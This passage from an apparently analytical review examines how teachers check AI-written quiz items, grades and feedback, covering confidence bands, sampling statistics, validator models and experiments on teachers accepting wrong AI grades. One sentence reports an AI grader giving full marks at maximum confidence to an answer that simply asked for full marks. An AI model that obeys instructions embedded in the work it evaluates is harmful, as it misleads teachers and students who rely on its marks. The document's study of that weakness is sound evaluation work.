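However, these results don't show that the sorting works. If it does, bad items should be least common among the green items, more common among the amber and most common among the red. The study reports a rejection rate only for amber items, and 100 items picked at random from the whole batch might also have produced 21 rejections. Yaacoub and colleagues say that red items typically involved incorrect answers or contradictions, but they give no counts and don't explain who judged the answers.

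### A score for the level, not for the key

The confidence score estimates how likely the classifier's predicted cognitive level for an item is to be right. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 0.95 means that the predicted level is right 95 times in 100, but the score doesn't measure whether the answer key is right.

If the model worded the invented item as "Identify the prime number: 21, 27, 29, 31", with 29 as the key, the item could be marked green even though 31 is also correct. The verb makes the level easy to classify, the model could accurately explain that the question tests whether students can apply a definition, and nothing in the item raises a concern about bias. The rule about contradictory explanations might stop it if the model also explained why 31 is wrong and the program detected that this explanation was false. But that would take a validator that checks the mathematics,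 and the description of the trial includes no such check.

Sound items can also score low. According to Yaacoub and colleagues, low-scoring items often had ambiguous phrasing or lacked explicit signs of the thinking required. A good question that begins "Which of these..." might be marked red because it has no verb showing what kind of thinking it requires, and a small rewording might turn it green without changing the answer key.

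The score may still be indirectly linked to whether the key is correct, because a model that handles a topic poorly may well write both a muddled question and a wrong key. The remark about red items suggests this. The trial cannot confirm it or rule it out, because it reports no review of the 198 green items, so the share with errors is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from VeriMath, where experts found mathematical errors in about 5 per cent of the items they reviewed, even though every item had passed automatic checks that covered the answer key. If the same share of the 198 green items were wrong, about ten faulty questions would have entered the item bank marked as certified. The subjects, models and checks differ, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

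In a direct test, instructors could judge 100 green items, 100 amber items and all 87 red items, mixed together and with the colours hidden. At about a minute an item, this would take roughly five hours.

### Where the time saving comes from

Reviewers in the trial took about 64 seconds per item without the explanations and highlighted words, and about 44 seconds with them, a reduction of 31 per cent. The study doesn't report whether the faster reviewers caught as many errors. Applied to the whole batch, its figures give the following reading times:

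| What the instructor reads | Items | Seconds per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without explanations | 500 | 64 | 8.9 |
| Amber only, without explanations | 215 | 64 | 3.8 |
| Amber only, with explanations | 215 | 44 | 2.6 |
| Amber and green, with explanations | 413 | 44 | 5.0 |

Sorting and explanations together save 6.3 hours. About 5.1 of those hours come from not reading the 285 green and red items, and only 1.2 from reading the amber items faster. So about four-fifths of the saving depends on the colours being right.

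Leaving red items unread carries little risk, but leaving green items unread is riskier. Reading the green items as well would take another 2.4 hours. The total would still be well below 8.9 hours, so a department that doesn't trust the green band could read all of it and keep more than half of the time saved.

### Whether green skips review

Yaacoub and colleagues let green items skip individual review. Programme committees look at the results at the end of each assessment cycle, but they see summary figures, such as the spread of cognitive levels and the rejection rate, which would not reveal a wrong answer key.

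Designers of grading tools face the same choice when they sort marks by confidence. In *Pensieve Grader*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their company's product for marking handwritten university work, which more than 20 institutions have used. It labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence, and instructors decide whether they must confirm a grade before it counts. High-confidence grades were accurate 95.4 per cent of the time, so about one in 22 was wrong. Accuracy for these grades ranged from 93.5 per cent in mathematics to 97.5 per cent in chemistry.

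The company estimates that the product cuts grading time by 65 per cent on average, but its formula leaves out the time needed to check high-confidence grades that are correct. It multiplies the average time per answer by the number of answers that remain after subtracting those grades. Out of 1,000 high-confidence grades, it would count only the time needed to review the 46 wrong ones. An instructor would have to read all 1,000 to find them. An instructor who reads none of them saves at least as much time as the formula predicts, but misses the 46 errors.

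One compromise is to let a person accept a whole band at once. The grading platform in *OASIS* (2026) lets evaluators accept high-confidence scores in bulk, so a human makes the decision, but possibly without reading anything. The platform marks each score as "pending", "accepted" or, if someone has overridden it, "reviewed". An auditor could not tell from these labels alone whether an evaluator had read a score and agreed with it or had accepted it in bulk.

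ClassQuest, a prototype that turns teaching documents into quizzes, by contrast requires a teacher to approve every new question. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026), a guide to the prototype, warns that a question can quote its source accurately and still have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that approval should involve more than pressing a button. Colour may make careful checking harder. In interviews about a mathematics-marking app, reported in *A Mixed User-Centered Approach to Enable Augmented Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025), teachers suggested that the colour of options marked correct led them to assume there was no error.

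### Random checks of green items

A department that lets green items skip review can still read a random sample of them. Yaacoub and colleagues recommend periodic sampling and re-auditing, mainly because models and their behaviour change, but they don't suggest how many items to read.

If a share *p* of green items is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. When a sample contains no errors, setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate among green items, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

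| Green items read, no error found | Error rate could still be as high as | Reading time at 44 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 6% | 37 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 198 | 1.5% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 3 hours 40 minutes |

If an instructor had read all 198 green items in the trial and found no errors, the true error rate for items this system marks green could still have been about 1.5 per cent. An instructor who missed nothing would have shown that those 198 items were free of errors, but the 1.5 per cent applies to the next batch. A department wants to know the error rate for that batch before it stops reading green items.

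Small samples can be pooled across batches as long as the model, the prompt and the rules stay the same. Fifty green items from each of six batches make 300, and checking them takes 37 minutes a batch. Mixing them unlabelled with the amber items would help the reviewer give both the same attention.

All of this assumes that the reader catches every error. If the reader catches only half, the error rate could still be about 3 per cent even when they find no errors in 198 items. An item from Nguyen and colleagues' VeriMath study shows how an error can survive expert review. It asks for the equation of a plane, and its key is 5*x* − 2*y* − 3*z* = 0. Another option, −5*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 0, is the same equation multiplied by −1, so the item has two correct answers, as the prime-number item does. Two expert reviewers rated it mathematically correct but failed it for poor clarity. The study reports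 its problems as a formatting or formula error and a missing or incorrect solution step.

### Where to put the threshold

Raising the green threshold sends more items to a person and lets fewer errors through, though how many fewer depends on the system. CHiLLER (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) marks short exam answers and sends the teacher any grade whose confidence score is below a threshold, which the teacher can change in the interface. The researchers tested it on 180 answers from a data-mining exam that had already been marked by hand, and 12 of its grades were wrong by two marks or more.

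| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Large errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 |

The first 19 answers are well worth reading, because more than two in five contain a large error. Raising the cutoff from 0.45 to 0.50 means reading ten more answers to find one more error, and raising it to 0.60 means reading another 24 to find two more. With only 12 errors in total, another exam could easily give a different pattern.

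The 0.50 threshold that Raikote and colleagues chose is not comparable with the 0.90 threshold for green items, because the first applies to grades and the second to cognitive levels. Even within one course, a threshold may not carry over from one year to the next. When the researchers scaled CHiLLER's confidence using earlier editions of the course, it was overconfident on the new exam, so they used teacher-marked answers from the new exam instead. They used 796 of that exam's 976 answers for training and validation, so the system would save the teacher little marking unless the class were much larger. No threshold can catch an error made with full confidence. A version of CHiLLER with too little training on the course gave full marks, at maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for full marks.

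In principle, the right threshold depends on the consequences of an error, so a single threshold won't suit both graded tests and practice quizzes. Measured in teacher time, reading an item is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the time needed to deal with the error later, exceeds the time needed to read it. If a wrong question in a graded test leads to 20 minutes of complaints and re-marking, and reading an item takes 44 seconds, then reading saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 3.7 per cent (44 divided by 1,200), provided the teacher would catch the error. A green band with 5 per cent errors should then be read in full. If the same question appears in a practice quiz and takes five minutes to put right, the threshold rises to about 15 per cent, and the band could go unread.

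### One light or several

A single colour combines several judgements, so a teacher who sees amber doesn't know whether to check the cognitive level, the wording or the answer key. An interface could instead show a separate colour for each quality. The prime-number question might then be green for cognitive level and red for correctness, so the teacher would know to check the answer options.

TAO, an assessment platform from Open Assessment Technologies, has announced a design of this kind. TAO's *Innovations for 21st Century Assessment Authoring* (2025) introduced the project it grew out of, a collaboration with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology that aims to build quality assurance into AI-written items. According to TAO's *Community update*, an undated forum post, users will see "traffic-light style scores per trait" and a consensus verdict from several validator models,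 and teachers will keep final approval. The lights may not yet be in the ordinary product, since TAO's user-guide page *Labs features* lists AI tools for creating items, tests and scoring rules but no quality lights.

*Robust LLM-as-a-Judge Validators for Assessing the Quality of Educational Exams* (Degiovanni, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the lights. The researchers drew up 14 criteria, including clarity, difficulty, workload and correctness, and prompted 17 language models to judge 2,071 school science, language and social science questions against them. The questions came from a published collection that the researchers assumed to be sound, so they counted any fault a model reported in them as a false alarm. They then planted faults. In one test, they marked a wrong option as the correct answer. The best three models caught 92, 85 and 80 per cent of these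 errors, and most of the others missed far more.

The definition of correctness also requires every distractor to be wrong, but the researchers did not plant any items with two right answers. The results therefore don't show how often the correctness light would flag the prime-number item. The wrong keys may have been easier to spot than in real use, because the prompt supplied the relevant lesson and, in the published example, a worked solution that gives the right option.

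More lights also mean more chances of a false alarm. GPT-4o, which caught 85 per cent of the wrong answer keys, failed 33 per cent of the supposedly sound questions on conciseness, 12 per cent on clarity and 9 per cent on whether the distractors would tempt anyone. At least 33 per cent of sound questions would therefore show at least one false warning. If failures on different criteria were independent, the figure would be about 59 per cent. On the same assumption, it would be about 8 per cent with Llama 3.3, which caught 92 per cent of the wrong keys. These models are now old, but a designer could repeat the calculation for a newer one before deciding how many lights to display.

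*CODE-GEN* (Duan, 2026) describes a question generator whose interface shows a validator's assessment of seven qualities beside each programming question, with buttons to agree or disagree. Subject experts agreed with 82.5 to 98.4 per cent of the assessments, depending on the quality. But they could see the validator's assessments when they answered, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they and the validator had judged the questions separately.

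If several models judge each question, designers must also decide how many must object before a light changes. TAO reports that combining models improved the results on correctness and difficulty, and Degiovanni and colleagues observed that different models find different faults in the same question. Whether a panel helps depends on the voting rule. To test whether models notice an unsuitable workload, the researchers relabelled primary-school questions as meant for the last year of secondary school, and secondary-school questions as meant for the first year of primary. The three models that did best on wrong answer keys caught 36, 25 and 11 per cent of these faults. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would catch about 14 per cent, fewer than the best model alone. A rule that lets any one model change the light would catch about 57 per cent but raise more false alarms.

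Real panels may do much worse than this, because models tend to miss the same things. TAO reports that in one set of results, at least one model detected the altered school grade in only about 5 per cent of cases. That figure may come from an early version of the prompts. Degiovanni and colleagues found that their prompts detected hardly any such faults until the criteria and the description of the students both used the phrase "Student Grade Level".

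## Interfaces that score, rank or mark up AI output against criteria

A red light for correctness shows a teacher that a question's answer options need checking, but not which option is wrong or why. Some interfaces add this detail by giving a reason for each score, marking the doubtful passage or linking to a source. Other programs use scores to choose which of several drafts a person sees.

### Two early designs

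HILL (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024) is a chat interface that adds a confidence score, source links and highlights on suspected errors to ChatGPT's answers. It was built for general use rather than for schools. After ChatGPT answers a question, the program prompts it again for sources, a list of errors and subjective statements in the answer, and a rating of the answer's accuracy. The user can open a panel that explains the suspected errors.

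The confidence score is a weighted average. ChatGPT's own accuracy rating counts for 50 per cent, the number of marked errors for 30, the sources for 10, and ratings for political slant and paid content for 5 each. Each marked error, up to four, lowers the score by 7.5 points out of 100, so an answer with one false sentence could still score 92.5.

Leiser and colleagues tested HILL on 128 questions, half of them designed to be unanswerable. ChatGPT got 38 wrong, and HILL marked errors in 24 of those answers, but also in 28 of the 90 correct ones. Marked answers were wrong 46 per cent of the time and unmarked ones 18 per cent, so the marks were somewhat useful. HILL's score was almost useless, averaging 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones. The test used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

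*Math Multiple Choice Question Generation via Human-Large Language Model Collaboration* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes HEDGE, a prototype for writing multiple-choice maths questions with teachers. GPT-4 first writes a question, its correct answer and an explanation, and the teacher corrects them. GPT-4 then uses the corrected version to write three distractors, each with the misconception behind it and feedback for a student who chooses it. The teacher edits these too and rates their quality from 1 to 5. Because there are two steps, the teacher can remove errors from the question before they affect the distractors.

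Four current or former mathematics teachers each made five multiple-choice items with GPT-4. They judged 14 of the 20 first drafts valid, but only 22 of the 60 sets of distractor, misconception and feedback. Two of those 22 were faulty. In another case, GPT-4 described √45 as a simplified surd, although it simplifies to 3√5. The teacher changed the question to one about simplifying √45, which was mathematically sound but tested the opposite of the intended skill.

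Lee and colleagues proposed showing teachers a larger bank of distractors to choose from and asking them to rank the misconceptions. Later designs give a separate judgement on each criterion instead of HILL's single score, and use models for some of the reviewing and ranking that HEDGE left to teachers.

### Scoring lessons on 24 criteria

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides teaching materials for schools in England, offers teachers a free AI lesson assistant called Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oak scores Aila's lessons automatically. Oak uses a separate prompt for each of 24 criteria, giving GPT-4o the relevant parts of a lesson and asking for a score and a justification. Nineteen criteria use a scale from 1 to 5, and five are true or false. The criteria include whether quiz answers are factual, whether the lesson suits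 the age group and whether a quiz repeats questions.

Oak built this scoring tool for its developers, who use it to compare versions of Aila. Teachers edit a lesson step by step as Aila writes it, but the design does not show them the scores. In 2024, Oak planned to add a program that would improve weak content before teachers see it and suggest which parts they should check carefully.

The published comparison with teachers covers one criterion, whether the answer options in a quiz question are "minimally different". Options that differ too obviously make a question easy to guess. Nineteen teachers rated 311 questions, with one teacher per question. At first, the automatic score matched the teacher's exactly for 19 per cent of questions and was lower for 75 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the prompt using the teachers' reasons for their ratings, adding a description of good distractors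 (wrong options) and some rated examples. Exact matches rose to 27 per cent, and scores within one point of the teacher's rose from 50 to 61 per cent. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.32.

That is still weak agreement, and some of the gain may not carry over to new material, because guidance in the new prompt was drawn from the same 311 questions. Only one teacher scored each question, so it is also unclear how closely two teachers would have agreed. The revised tool still gave a lower score than the teacher on 62 per cent of questions. Clark and colleagues prefer this to scoring too high because it flags more possible problems. This is reasonable for developers looking for patterns across thousands of lessons, but a teacher with one lesson would face many false alarms.

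A high score on this criterion also doesn't show that the key, the answer marked as correct, is right. In the invented prime-number item, 31 is about as similar to 29 as a distractor can be, so the item should score well. One of Oak's examples asks what type of government France became "immediately after the Revolution". The key is a constitutional monarchy, and one distractor is a democratic republic. France adopted a monarchical constitution in 1791 and became a republic in 1792, so the answer depends on what "immediately after" means. The teacher and the revised prompt both gave the question 4 out of 5, and neither justification mentioned the ambiguity. Applying Oak's criterion for factual answers might have revealed this, but the study doesn't report a comparison with teachers for that criterion.

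### Agreement differs between criteria

*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of automatic checks on multiple-choice questions. One study tested SAQUET, a toolkit Moore helped develop that checks questions for 19 writing flaws. Its decisions matched those of human experts 94 per cent of the time. But the experts had reported a flaw in only 356 of 5,149 decisions, so a program that never reported a flaw would have matched them 93 per cent of the time.

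The results for individual criteria are more useful. SAQUET's F1 score for detecting "all of the above" options was between 0.80 and 1.00, depending on the subject. For questions with more than one correct answer it was between 0 and 0.46, although only 12 of the 271 questions had this fault. The toolkit was therefore most reliable on flaws a teacher can see at a glance, and poor at finding the fault in the prime-number item. In another study in the review, GPT-4 found all seven duplicates in a set of faulty dentistry questions but only one of six wrong or missing answers. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks, but an interface that reports one accuracy figure for all criteria will still hide such differences.

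Scores can also depend on which model assigns them. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared AI-written questions with real ones from the SAT, a US university admissions test, on 24 criteria. For freedom from hallucinations, a Gemini model gave the real questions an average of 4.18 and the AI-written ones about 4.9, while an OpenAI model gave the real questions 5.00. The paper attributes the low Gemini score to errors in extracting the SAT text from a PDF. A teacher who uploaded a scanned worksheet could get a similarly misleading warning. A written reason beside the score might help explain it.

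### Marking the suspect passage

*AIriskEval-edu Demo* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface of AIriskEval-edu, a system from the Autonomous University of Madrid for checking short explanations of school questions. It covers five risks: factual errors, missing depth, irrelevant content, unsuitability for the student's level and ideological bias. Each risk has a green or red indicator and a confidence score. If a risk is red, the interface highlights the passage responsible and shows the reason when the user hovers over it.

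Users can check stored AI-written explanations with GPT-5.5, a small model running on the institution's own computers, or both side by side. They can also type in their own explanation, which only the local model checks, so the text does not have to leave the institution.

The researchers trained the local model on *AIriskEval-edu* (2026), a dataset of 1,639 explanations for 170 questions. An earlier dataset, *EduEVAL-DB* (2026), had 854 explanations. Human teachers wrote some of the explanations, and a language model wrote the rest while playing teachers who were, for example, rambling, inaccurate, sarcastic or overly advanced.

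In tests, both models detected most risks accurately. On factual accuracy, the average error was 0.051 for GPT-5.5 and 0.057 for the local model, or about one wrong decision in 20 if the measure used yes-or-no answers. The local model did better on the other four risks, particularly on missing depth, where its average error was 0.023, compared with 0.228 for GPT-5.5.

Irigoyen and colleagues scored the highlighting by dividing the number of words or characters shared by the model's passage and the reference passage by the number covered by at least one of them. If a false claim is ten words long and the model highlights those ten plus six others, the score is 10 divided by 16, or about 0.63. Both models scored about 0.95 or more for irrelevant content and unsuitable level. For factual errors, GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 and the local model 0.61, so the highlighting was least precise for the risk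 that matters most to someone looking for hallucinations. An average of 0.61 could mean that most marks are slightly too long, which a teacher could tolerate, or that some are exact and others are in the wrong place, which would mislead the teacher.

These figures mostly measure how well the models detect planted faults. The researchers derived the labels largely from the kind of teacher the model was playing, and two experienced teachers reviewed only about 30 per cent of the dataset. A model playing an inaccurate teacher may make mistakes that are more obvious than those of a model meant to give correct answers. A sarcastic tone is also much easier to locate than a wrong date.

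Highlighting can't show missing depth, because an omission has no position in the text. The same problem would arise with a fill-in-the-blank question whose answer key leaves out an acceptable answer. A written explanation can identify what is missing, but the user has to read the whole text to confirm it.

### Reviewing feedback before students receive it

Feedback on student work is slow for a teacher to check, because every comment concerns a different submission. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; earlier version called Dean of LLM Tutors) proposes that a second model review each comment before the student receives it. A tutor model writes one or more drafts. A dean model reads the assignment, the student's work and the drafts, and scores the drafts on 16 criteria. It then releases the best draft or has the tutor model write a new one. In this basic design, the student sees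 no scores and no person approves the feedback, although the researchers recommend regular human audits and clear rules for passing failed feedback to a person.

Six criteria cover the quality of the content, such as whether the feedback is specific and clear, and are scored from 0 to 2. Seven record whether the feedback includes particular kinds of guidance, such as next steps. The last three are yes-or-no checks for hallucinations: claims that contradict the assignment or the student's work, claims that contradict each other, and claims that contradict known facts. A single hallucination reduces the safety score from 100 to 0. The researchers report safety separately, so good writing cannot raise that score.

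Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on synthetic computer science assignments. After further training on 100 of these, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on the rest 79.8 per cent of the time, close to the 78.3 per cent that the human coders averaged in a trial on 16 pieces.

It did much worse on hallucinations. The approximate counts below are derived from the accuracy, F1 and chance-corrected agreement that the study gives for each reviewing model. The test had 300 hallucination labels, three for each of 100 pieces of feedback, and the human coders marked about 62 hallucinations.

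| Reviewing model | Accuracy | Hallucinations found (of about 62) | False alarms (of about 238) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with instructions only | 80.7% | 5 | 1 |
| o3-pro with instructions and examples | 86.0% | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 after further training | 81.3% | 25 | 19 |

A reviewer that never reported a hallucination would have been 79 per cent accurate. Even the most accurate model missed about two-thirds of the hallucinations, and this result may overstate its performance, because the human coders could consult hallucination labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own labels. The models date from 2025, and current ones may miss fewer.

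Suppose, as an invented example with similar rates, that 20 of 100 drafts contain a hallucination, and the dean rejects 40 per cent of these and 8 per cent of the sound drafts. It passes 12 faulty drafts and about 74 sound ones, so 14 per cent of the released feedback is faulty, down from 20 per cent without the review. Replacing the rejected drafts doesn't lower this figure, because the replacements contain errors at the same rate and the dean misses the same share of them.

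The researchers did not run this cycle of rejection and rewriting, and no students received the feedback. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that rewriting can introduce new problems. In one study in Moore and Diana's review, models revised general-knowledge questions after an automatic check had found writing flaws in them. The share of questions with two or more detected flaws fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but the check found new flaws in more than half of the revised questions. In another study, a system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. Reviewers therefore need to check the whole of a revised draft, including the parts that were sound before.

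### Ranking candidates

A teacher who needs one question can ask a model for several, score each against a rubric (a list of criteria with a scale for each) and look at the highest-scoring ones first. This is practical because extra drafts take little effort to generate, but the program has to combine each question's scores into a single ranking.

Christhilf, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment Through Learning Engineering*, developed a rubric for AI-written reading questions. Two criteria are pass or fail: the intended answer must be clearly correct and the distractors clearly wrong. The other five are scored from 1 to 4. The rubric was made for human raters and does not specify how to combine the scores.

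Here are two invented candidates for a quiz on prime numbers:

- Item A: "Which of these is prime? 27, 29, 33, 39." Key: 33.
- Item B: "Look carefully at the four numbers below and decide which one of them is prime. 4, 7, 10, 100." Key: 7.

Item A is concise and its options are all plausible, but its key is wrong, since 33 is 3 × 11 and the prime is 29. Item B is correct but wordy, and a student could find the answer by spotting the only odd number. A reviewer might score them as follows:

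| Criterion | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Key is correct (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Distractors are wrong (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance (1 to 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 4 | 3 |
| Options similar in form (1 to 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Distractors plausible (1 to 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Distractors distinct (1 to 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2.86 | 2.14 |

The average ranks item A, whose answer key is wrong, above item B. Converting every criterion to a scale from 0 to 1 narrows the gap, but item A still leads by 0.71 to 0.67. The program should instead discard any item that fails either of the two pass-or-fail tests, then average the other five scores for the items that remain. Item A then drops out and the teacher sees item B. If every candidate fails, the program should show none and generate more.

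Suppose that 10 per cent of candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and that writing quality is unrelated to whether the key is right. Ranking by writing quality alone will put a question with a wrong key first 10 per cent of the time, however many candidates there are. If a test of the key first removes 85 per cent of the questions with wrong keys and none with correct ones, this falls to about 1.6 per cent. Generating more candidates won't lower that rate further, because it depends on how many wrong keys the test misses.

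Another way to stop good writing from hiding a wrong key is to let the weakest criterion limit the overall score. The commercial validator used by Chen, Lin and colleagues does this and passes an item only if its overall score exceeds 0.85. Item A would fail under this rule, but so would item B, because the rule doesn't distinguish a dull distractor from a wrong key. Counting flags has a similar weakness because, as Moore and Diana point out, a raw count gives a small grammatical clue the same weight as a second correct answer.

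*Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) describes a model that ranks distractors by comparing two at a time. For each pair, the model writes out its reasoning and then chooses the one it predicts students are more likely to pick.

Ranking distractors by how likely students are to choose them is sensible, since a distractor that nobody chooses is useless, but the program first needs to confirm that every candidate is wrong. Otherwise, if it compared 27 and 31 for the original prime-number item, it would probably choose 31, the correct answer, because students who know their primes would pick it.

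Model judges may have the same weakness. In *D-GEN* (2025), which introduces a model for writing distractors, the researchers suspected that GPT-4o gave higher scores to some distractors that were correct answers, and relied on human evaluation instead. People can find this judgement difficult too. When two experts applied the rubric by Christhilf and colleagues to 200 questions, their agreement after discussion was perfect on whether the key was correct and lowest, at 0.79, on whether the distractors were clearly wrong.

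### The work each format leaves to the user

A score takes a second to read, but a low score for a ten-sentence explanation leaves the teacher with all ten sentences to check, which can take several minutes. Users also have to learn what the scores mean in a particular system. One of the five people Leiser and colleagues interviewed about HILL thought a confidence score of 77 per cent was too low to rely on, yet the wrong answers in the test had an average score of 82 per cent.

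Marking specific passages gives the teacher less to check. If the interface highlights "31 is not prime, because 3 × 11 = 31", the teacher only has to check one multiplication. A written reason can make the check faster, but it can mislead the teacher if it is wrong. The next section describes an experiment that compared text explanations with highlighting. The main drawback of marking is that errors in unmarked text are easy to overlook. In the HILL test, a user who checked only the marked answers would have read 41 per cent of all answers and could have caught at most 24 of the 38 errors.

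Checking a source takes the most work, because the user has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim, but it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Six of the nine people who tried HILL's prototypes named source links among the most helpful features. But a link can reassure people who never open it. One interviewee said that even a link to Wikipedia increased confidence, on the assumption that the answer came from that page.

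That assumption was unsafe in HILL because ChatGPT supplied the web addresses after it had written the answer, and the program checked only that each page loaded. About half of the addresses failed this check in early trials, and a page that loads may still not support the answer. One of the prototypes quoted sources directly within the answer, which saves the user from searching a page, provided the program copied the words from a real source. An interface could show page 12 of a class textbook beside the invented claim that the page lists the primes, and the teacher would see at once that the list was missing.

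## Experiments in which teachers and tutors check AI output

A highlight or a source link leads to a correction only if someone notices it, believes it and changes the material. To measure how often that happens, researchers need material with known faults and people who must decide what to do with it. The closest experiments with teachers and tutors use grades and verdicts, which are easier to prepare than faulty lessons.

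### A wrong grade beside marked work

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an online experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one student's exercise in their own subject area, along with a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was three points too low in the harsh version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and three points too high in the generous version, where only one was right and the fair grade was 2. Teachers were told that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Software randomly assigned the version and the stated source, and each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

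The mistake was the same under both labels, so any difference in results between them comes from what teachers believed about its source. The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points away, and one who gave 7 in the harsh version was 1 point away.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
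|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The published figure is that the remaining error was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference, 0.30, divided by 1.39. The raw difference is 0.20, or 14 per cent. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but one group may still happen to include more teachers from a strict county or subject. Adjusting for county and subject raises the difference to 0.26. Adjusting also for personal characteristics, such as age, education, experience and how generously each teacher had graded a practice exercise, raises it to 0.30. Such adjustments are normal, and the interval includes both the raw and the adjusted figures, so the increase can't be estimated more precisely than roughly a tenth to a third.

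On average, teachers corrected a little over half of the 3-point error in the suggested grade when they thought a colleague had made it, and a little under half when they thought an AI had. The error that remained under both labels may matter more than the difference between the two labels' results. If every teacher had either kept the suggested 5 or given an 8, these averages would mean that 46 per cent kept the colleague's grade and 53 per cent kept the AI's. Some of the remaining gap from the fair grade may reflect considered judgement, since a teacher could reasonably think that the one wrong answer mattered more than the others. The effect of the label held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

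When the AI's grade was too generous, the label had no detectable effect. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, although a separate test found that the label's effect differed between the two versions. Goulas and colleagues describe teachers as sceptical of generous AI grades, but the teachers' final grades were about 1.8 points from the fair grade, further away than in the harsh version.

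In the harsh version, the AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). In each comparison, the effect among the other teachers was small and could have been zero. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because an effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another without a real difference between them. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because some of the intervals overlap. If the difference in technological skills is real, it is a concern for schools that put their keenest users in charge of AI.

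After the grading, they also asked teachers how able and how responsible the grader seemed. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the two perceptions overlap. The explanation is hard to follow because the paper reports in one place that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, but elsewhere explains the effect by saying that the AI label went with higher perceived ability. On average, the teachers were not keen to let AI grade, rating their willingness at −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5.

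### From a labelled grade to an AI-written question

This check was unusually easy because the answers were already marked and a teacher only had to count the right ones. The experiment therefore tests whether teachers overrule a wrong suggestion when the evidence is in front of them, which is the last step in checking an AI-written item. An equivalent test for the prime-number item would print "29 and 31 are both prime" under the question and record which teachers change the item, whereas a real reviewer would first have to discover that both numbers are prime.

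Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who let visible grading errors stand are even less likely to find subtler flaws in teaching material. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the grading results could overstate or understate how well teachers catch errors in teaching material. A teacher can compromise on a grade, and may move from 5 to 7 out of respect for the first marker, but an answer key is either right or wrong. The teachers also had little at stake, since the survey took about seven minutes, no student received the grade, and each completed response earned a charity 50 cents. Each teacher saw only one suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how well teachers stay attentive over a batch of 200 questions.

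Most AI-written material comes without a colleague's version to compare it with, and some isn't labelled as AI-written. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each revised a mathematics learning goal after reading feedback from an expert, a peer or a language model, without knowing which. They recognised the model's feedback 36 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent or so expected from guessing among three sources. They also took up more of the model's suggestions (52 per cent) than of the human ones. Uptake was higher when the feedback was better, and had no clear link with who the trainees thought had written it. This is mildly reassuring about how trainees treat good advice, but the experiment did not test whether they would reject a wrong suggestion.

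According to Monash Business School's August 2026 account of the Greek experiment, *AI blind spot*, the researchers are developing training to show teachers how and when they are likely to misjudge AI output.

### Verdicts with reasons and highlights

Many interfaces show the teacher a validator's verdict and some grounds for it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of grounds, a written reason and highlighting. Their 95 participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of an online panel, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise had to name something the student did and link it to effort, so a bare "good job" didn't qualify. Tutors had written the praise in a training exercise, and GPT-4 supplied the verdicts. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

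Each participant judged 20 responses with no AI and 20 with each of four kinds of advice. GPT-4 had agreed with the experts 88 per cent of the time in an earlier test, but the researchers chose the cases so that its advice was right exactly 80 per cent of the time. Each cell of the table gives the figure for tutors first, then the figure for non-tutors.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Wrong where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right | Seconds per response |
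|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
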